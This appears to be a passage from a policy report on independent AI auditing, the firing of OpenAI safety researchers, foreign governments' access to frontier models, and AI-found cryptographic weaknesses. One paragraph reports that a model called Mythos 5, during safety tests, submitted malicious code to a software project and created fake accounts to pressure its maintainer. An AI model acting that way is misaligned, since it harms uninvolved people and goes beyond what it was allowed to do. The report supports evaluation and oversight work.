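Under the proposal, each finding would also list the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer held, so that readers would not rely on old results. For instance, a conclusion that depended on agents having no internet access would expire the day the company gave them access. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted copy.

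Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they stand to benefit from demand for them. But they also propose a body to supervise auditors, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges.

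### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It relies on donations and, according to its fundraising page, does not accept gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Few other evaluators could afford to do such work unpaid.

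Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. The money could train many of the evaluators the field lacks. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and if it criticised Anthropic, it would be criticising a partner in a very large joint investment. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess does not address that conflict. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

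So far developers have also chosen their own evaluators. Most of those chosen have been respected, but a company that dislikes a report can choose someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option would be for every large developer to pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the evaluators it assigns. The developer could object to a particular person on security grounds but could not pick a replacement. Assigned evaluators might know less about the company at first, but their independence would outweigh that disadvantage.

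The OpenAI investigation would have been harder for researchers without wealthy backers. Its computing cost about $67,000 a day, so a university group with a $100,000 grant would have run out of money on the second day. The work also required access that an ordinary customer could not have bought. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off safeguards that had blocked their analysis.

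A common fund could give such researchers computing credits without telling developers who had received them. The credits would help them test public models, but not internal systems. Evaluators could also publish tests that others can repeat on open models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Both measures would let a small university team check parts of what better-funded evaluators claim, though neither would have let it investigate the break-in.

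### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

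After OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also worried that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three considered the company's reasons pretexts and worried that it might retreat from a recent safety commitment.

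OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It called the conduct a breach of trust and told NPR it had not abandoned its safety commitment. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also answered the letter in an internal memo.

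Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have sent something that a rule prohibited. The policy and the messages would help settle the question, but OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had shared. It may have good reasons, including their privacy and the sensitivity of the material. But OpenAI's remaining employees need to know what they may tell an evaluator, and a dismissal without a public explanation gives them a reason to say as little as possible.

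### Legal protection for people who speak up

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, protects some employees who report AI risks. Its law, SB 53, covers staff at frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the report but do not have to prove it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

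The law protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to a private evaluator such as METR. It also does not cover every safety concern, since many useful remarks to an evaluator are about a weak test or a missing log rather than an imminent catastrophe. California's general whistleblower law covers suspected violations of almost any law, but it too mainly protects reports to public bodies and to people inside the company.

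The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. Those rules cover contractors as well as employees and protect people who report internally or to an authority. They protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no action. An informal conversation with a visiting evaluator does not fit easily into any of these categories.

An employee who shares the same fact with the attorney general and with METR may be legally protected only for telling the attorney general. Developers could fix this in their contracts with evaluators without waiting for a new law. The contract could allow staff to answer any question within the assessment's scope, name someone who must decide within a day whether a sensitive document can be shared, and forbid punishment for answers given in good faith. Charnock and colleagues recommend protecting evaluators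 too, by giving them a legal safe harbour for work within the agreed scope and ensuring that no confidentiality clause overrides their right to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

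## Allies and smaller states without access, June to December 2026

The evaluators who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 came from private organisations, most of them American. Foreign governments had no comparable access, although a model trained in California can help someone attack a hospital in Lisbon or Nairobi. Their knowledge of the newest models depended largely on decisions made by the companies and the US government.

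### Five ways to learn about a foreign model

A state can learn about a model built elsewhere by testing it in its own institute, using legal powers over companies that sell in its market, getting a briefing from an ally, receiving information from the company as a favour, or reading published work.

An institute can produce first-hand evidence only if it has a model to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. Britain therefore has a strong institute that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

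The EU can use its legal powers without a developer's goodwill, but only over models on the European market. In September Anthropic offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations, so the European Commission would probably have struggled to demand access to it. The Commission would have had a better claim to documents about Fable 5.1, the public version.

An ally's briefing can include information too secret to publish, but the ally chooses the subject and timing, and the recipient often cannot pass the information on. Published work is available to everyone and cannot be taken back, but it usually arrives last and with the least detail.

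In the table below, middle powers are countries such as Canada, Japan and Brazil that have economic or diplomatic weight but are not AI superpowers.

| Route | UK | EU | Middle powers | Low-income states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own testing institute | AISI | AI Office, and the cybersecurity agency ENISA | Some, including Japan | Almost none |
| Legal power over developers | None to compel access | Yes, for models sold in Europe | Few | Almost none, and a small market to bargain with |
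| Ally's briefing | Yes, from the US | Mainly through member states | Depends on ties with Washington | Rare |
| Company's favour | Usually, with a gap in September and October | Mythos 5, after months of talks | Case by case | Rare |
| Published work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone has time to read it |

### Britain asks for an exemption in June

In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU lost that offer on June 12, when the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

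According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend pressing the White House for an exemption. An unnamed source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, and Britain did not get it.

An exemption alone might not have helped much, since Anthropic had no quick way to tell British users from other foreigners.

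The Next Web also reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built into their work. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few of them can have relied on it heavily. The greater worry was that Washington might do the same to a model people had used for a year. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider.

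American organisations regained access first. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100 on June 26. When the export controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos to international partners. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July.

### AISI loses its early look at new models

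Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access (summarised in The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

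The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). At that point, AISI's reported lack of access to Mythos 5.1 could have been one company's decision about one product.

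It looked more like a policy after Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. An unnamed senior US official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

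OpenAI's early sharing of GPT-6 Astra doesn't necessarily contradict the US official, because American agencies may have finished with the model before AISI received it. The timing also doesn't show whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the government's request or on its own initiative. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to expand access to international partners.

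On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access after close work with the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the restoration of access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan, asked whether the arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

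| Event | Confirmed on the record | Known only from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| Britain seeks an exemption, June | Narayan said the ban affected defence | The White House's answer |
| AISI does not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access | Officials' fears of protectionism |
| AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office | None of the main facts |
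| White House asks for US tests first | No public confirmation by the White House or either company in September | The request, the office behind it and the reason |
| AISI's access returns, October | Narayan | None of the main facts |

Commentators drew opposite lessons from the September reports. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. The two views are hard to reconcile, because a British law could punish a company for withholding a model but could not protect the company from an American order to withhold it. A company facing both might stop selling in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States.

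### The European Union gets the older model

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after months of talks, but Bloomberg reported that the agency still did not have Mythos 5.1. European officials could therefore study a model that Anthropic had already replaced and that American organisations had been using since June.

Testers can still use an older model to measure its effects on European software, train their staff and develop tests to reuse on its successor. But they cannot tell from it whether the successor has new abilities, which is the most important question on the day of a release.

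### How much early access is worth

After a launch, AISI can buy access to the public version of a model like any other customer. If it waits until then, it loses access to the version without safeguards, conversations with engineers and the chance to have a flaw fixed before anyone exploits it.

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel warns against treating early access as better in itself. Developers acknowledge that many of their pre-release tests use harmless substitutes for real attacks, and that results vary with the tools built around a model. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and the group's own tools to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Knowing about an unreleased model would not have helped those targets. Hurel worries that attention to frontier models draws effort away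 from login controls, protection against phishing and checks on suppliers' software, which governments can improve without anyone's permission.

Early results do give states time to make such improvements. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Criminals can run open models too. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, an open model of similar skill would have appeared between early August and early November. A state that heard about Mythos two months late would have lost between 29% and 50% of its time to prepare.

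Testing a dangerous model also carries risks. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to the analysis AISI (2026) published in October. Nobody was harmed. An American official who wanted fewer foreign bodies handling such models could cite this incident, although OpenAI's agents did far worse in the company's own tests that month. A country considering founding an institute would need to budget for a secure place to run the tests.

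### The cryptography findings of December

In early December, governments learned of a different kind of finding, about a weakness in systems they already used rather than a model they might buy.

When two computers set up a private connection, they usually agree on a secret key over a line that others can watch. This is safe only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that even a future quantum computer should not be able to solve. NIST publishes standards for it that anyone may use.

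On November 30, Anthropic published research describing a theoretical quantum attack on the new post-quantum standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations should keep to their timetables for adopting the standards, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

On Wednesday the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not describe the discoveries or say whether they were related to Monday's research. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. But in a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented this as the NSA disagreeing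 with its own government. The two messages are compatible if the danger is years away for most people but serious for military secrets, though readers had to infer this themselves.

The confusion could have done harm because the two findings had opposite implications. Someone who thought the NSA was talking about Anthropic's published research might have concluded that the new standards were shaky and postponed the switch, when the NSA wanted people to switch sooner.

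On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the published research. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

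On Saturday, December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the discoverers. In a joint statement, they said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but they named no other government that they had told.

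| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses, from the companies | "In recent months"; the companies are withholding the exact dates |
| Britain's NCSC | Enough to call the discovery new and valid | By December 3 |
| Operators of sensitive US networks | That they should speed up their migration at once | December 2 |
| Everyone else | That some systems in use have a weakness, with no immediate threat | December 2 and 3 |
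| Everyone else | Who found it, and that the post-quantum standards do not share it | December 5 |

The public still did not know which algorithms were weak, how weak they were, or what an attacker would need. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), from the Pakistani newspaper The News International, shows how the news reached a country without access. The article was based on the British prime minister's office agreeing with the NSA, and it also mentioned Anthropic's separate research. A Pakistani official who read it on December 3 was getting an American assessment through the British government.

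### What a state outside the circle could do

The companies' advice narrows the search a little. Post-quantum standards replace the algorithms that computers use to agree on keys and to sign documents, so the weakness is probably in one of those rather than in the ciphers that scramble the data afterwards. A government with no further information could still take these steps:

1. List the systems that use such algorithms, including those run by suppliers.
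2. Start with information that must stay secret for a long time, such as health records and diplomatic messages. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once the method becomes available.
3. Install automatic updates. Whitehouse said that people who use reputable services and updated devices would get the stronger protection without doing anything, and that it already covered about 70% of British internet traffic.
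4. Where possible, agree on keys with an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker would have to break both. This also guards against a later discovery about the new standards.
5. Buy systems in which engineers can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything else. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), public guidance for organisations making the switch, treats this as part of the migration.

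All of this can be done without a security clearance, but it takes engineers, and they work less efficiently when they don't know the details. Suppose a small country's ministries have 200 systems to convert and enough staff to convert 40 a year. If only 50 use the weak algorithm and the government knows which, it can fix those in 15 months. If it doesn't know and converts systems in an order unrelated to the weakness, it will probably need almost the full five years to reach the last of the 50, and about 25 will still be exposed after two and a half years. Converting the most important systems first protects the most sensitive secrets sooner but doesn't shorten the whole job. The disadvantage would be smaller if nearly every system used the weak algorithm, because nearly all of them would then need urgent conversion anyway.

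States can also learn from what informed organisations do. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migration deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Britain's public timetable still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, more than three years longer. The comparison is imperfect, since a young technology company can change its systems more easily than a health service, and the developers have unusually valuable secrets. But a finance ministry in Ghana or Peru deciding whether 2030 is soon enough should probably give more weight to the companies' deadline than to the reassurances. Whitehouse himself warned that Britain's dates were not optional.

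### Withholding the details without stopping the research

Most software has an owner who can fix a flaw before researchers publish the details, but no single owner can fix a mathematical weakness in a common algorithm. Millions of organisations would have to replace the algorithm, some in equipment that nobody has updated for years, and this would take far longer than the 90 days researchers usually wait before publishing. Naming the algorithm would also show every rival research team where to look. Telling 190 governments in confidence would have much the same effect as publishing, since some would leak the information and others would use it.

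This is a good case for hiding the method. The case for hiding the algorithm's name is somewhat weaker, because defenders need the name more than anything else to decide what to replace first. Whether to reveal the name depends on how much it would help an attacker, which only people who know the method can judge. For now, those people are in the companies and a few governments.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) addressed whether such research should continue at all. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. People trust an algorithm because experts have tried to break it for years and failed. In the companies' summary, she argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If honest researchers stopped looking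 for weaknesses, only less honest people would know about them.

Goldwasser's argument supports searching for weaknesses, which is compatible with keeping the results secret for a while, but it also limits how long secrecy can work. Suppose the models that found the weaknesses were released in January 2027, and open models trailed them in mathematics by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking. Comparable open models would then arrive between May and August 2027. They might not find the same weaknesses, and nobody has shown that the gap is the same in mathematics. Still, a state planning around 2030 would be assuming that the secret lasts for years, and her argument gives it little reason to assume that.

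In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) read the joint statement as strong evidence that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. The two companies that made the discovery issued the statement after consulting a government that had its own reasons to avoid panic. The NCSC's agreement adds some reassurance, but the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans, and nobody outside these few organisations could check the claim.

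### Pressure for national models

RUSI and Chatham House published their warnings around the time of the June shutdown, so they were mostly predicting its effects. Hurel expected the shutdown to encourage other countries to build their own models. She cited the European Commission's technological sovereignty package and a British industry group, including the arms company BAE Systems, that planned a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

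The shutdown strengthened the case for these projects, but many of them began before it. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, four months before the directive. Britain already had its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. Hurel's other examples include SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in South Asia and Falcon in the Middle East, whose first version dates from 2023. Their makers also wanted models that work well in local languages, a goal that did not depend on US restrictions.

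A national model is also less independent than its name suggests. UlizaLlama, the African example, is built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Hurel acknowledges clear limits to the idea of full independence. A national model can keep a public service running when a foreign supplier withdraws, and building one teaches engineers how models fail, but a government can't use it to find out what Mythos 5.1 can do to its power grid.

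### The turn to open Chinese models

Hurel's second prediction was that restrictions would push countries towards open models, many of them Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was already the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, Singapore's national programme was building on it, and Huawei was marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. This suggests that Chinese companies were well placed to benefit, but not that the June directive sent anyone to them, since open models are also cheap, adaptable and free of American safeguards that block some legitimate security work. If use of Chinese models rose more after June in the countries that had lost access than elsewhere, that would be evidence of a shift.

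Open models have a large advantage for a state that wants to assess risk, because its researchers get full white-box access that nobody can cancel. AISI usually gets less than that from an American developer. But the state has to take on work that a developer would otherwise do. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the newcomers that scored poorly in the 2025 transparency index, so users get little documentation.

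### Less evidence for everyone

Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI. This claim has the best support of the three. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April was public within six days, and a bank in Jakarta could use it as easily as one in London. By September, CAISI had stopped publishing and AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1, so neither of the two best-known government testers published an independent evaluation when that model came out.

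American officials might answer that their own tests covered the main dangers and that they could warn allies privately. The cryptography case suggests that they sometimes do warn Britain, but countries with weaker ties to the United States got only a press release.

Three international efforts offer those countries something more regular:

- The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research with the help of more than 100 experts and advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. A ministry with one official working on AI can learn from it which risks have good evidence behind them. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview, and its writers cannot review what companies have not disclosed.
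- The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, produced after a meeting in April 2025, lists research priorities. It covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. It helps a university in a smaller country choose work that others will use, but it contains no findings about particular models.
- The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, includes Kenya and Singapore as well as richer members. In 2025 some of its institutes jointly tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English.

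The language tests are the most useful of these for a country far from the frontier, because an American developer may never have run them. A country could run them without asking for favours, because anyone could download the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so a new institute can run the same tests as an established one and compare the results.

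These efforts can supply methods, general knowledge and evidence about open models, but they cannot supply a timely warning about a closed model unless a member with access is willing and allowed to share what it knows. AISI's agreements with developers require it to keep some of that information confidential. The governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 planned to share a model's test results with other countries where people would use it. Three years later, a country outside the main alliances still has no agreed way to request those results.

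### What middle powers could do together

Chatham House suggested that governments use the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, to build cooperation among middle powers, starting with a trusted public account of AI risks. It was more wary of a scheme for "trusted partners" that G7 leaders had discussed in June, which might restore access for a few rich allies while widening the gap between them and everyone else.

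Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because AISI belongs to neither AI superpower. They recommend research on verification, meaning ways to check what an AI developer or an AI agent has done. This research would still be useful if early access ended again. Washington might not see AISI as neutral, though. McBride thinks a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

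Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister by September, wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) gives the agreement's core principle as humans always keeping control of AI systems. Most governments could sign up to that principle without changing anything, and a promise about information would be easier to check.

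Burnham had set a small example of sharing a risk assessment on the day he announced his plan. AISI had written to him on November 29 that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that current safety methods had "significant limitations". The next day, he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to publish it that afternoon (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Publication would let other governments, such as Senegal's, read the letter a day after the British prime minister did.

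That was possible because the letter contained no trade secrets or attack methods. For findings that do, middle powers could ask for two things that expose neither. First, whenever an institute tests a model sold in their countries, it would tell them that the test took place and whether it led to a safety fix. Second, when a discovery affects technology used everywhere, as the cryptographic weaknesses do, the governments that know the details would give every national cybersecurity team the same list of what to replace first, on the same day. Drawing up a list that helps defenders more than attackers would be difficult, and for some discoveries may be impossible. The NSA has presumably had to set such priorities for American networks already.
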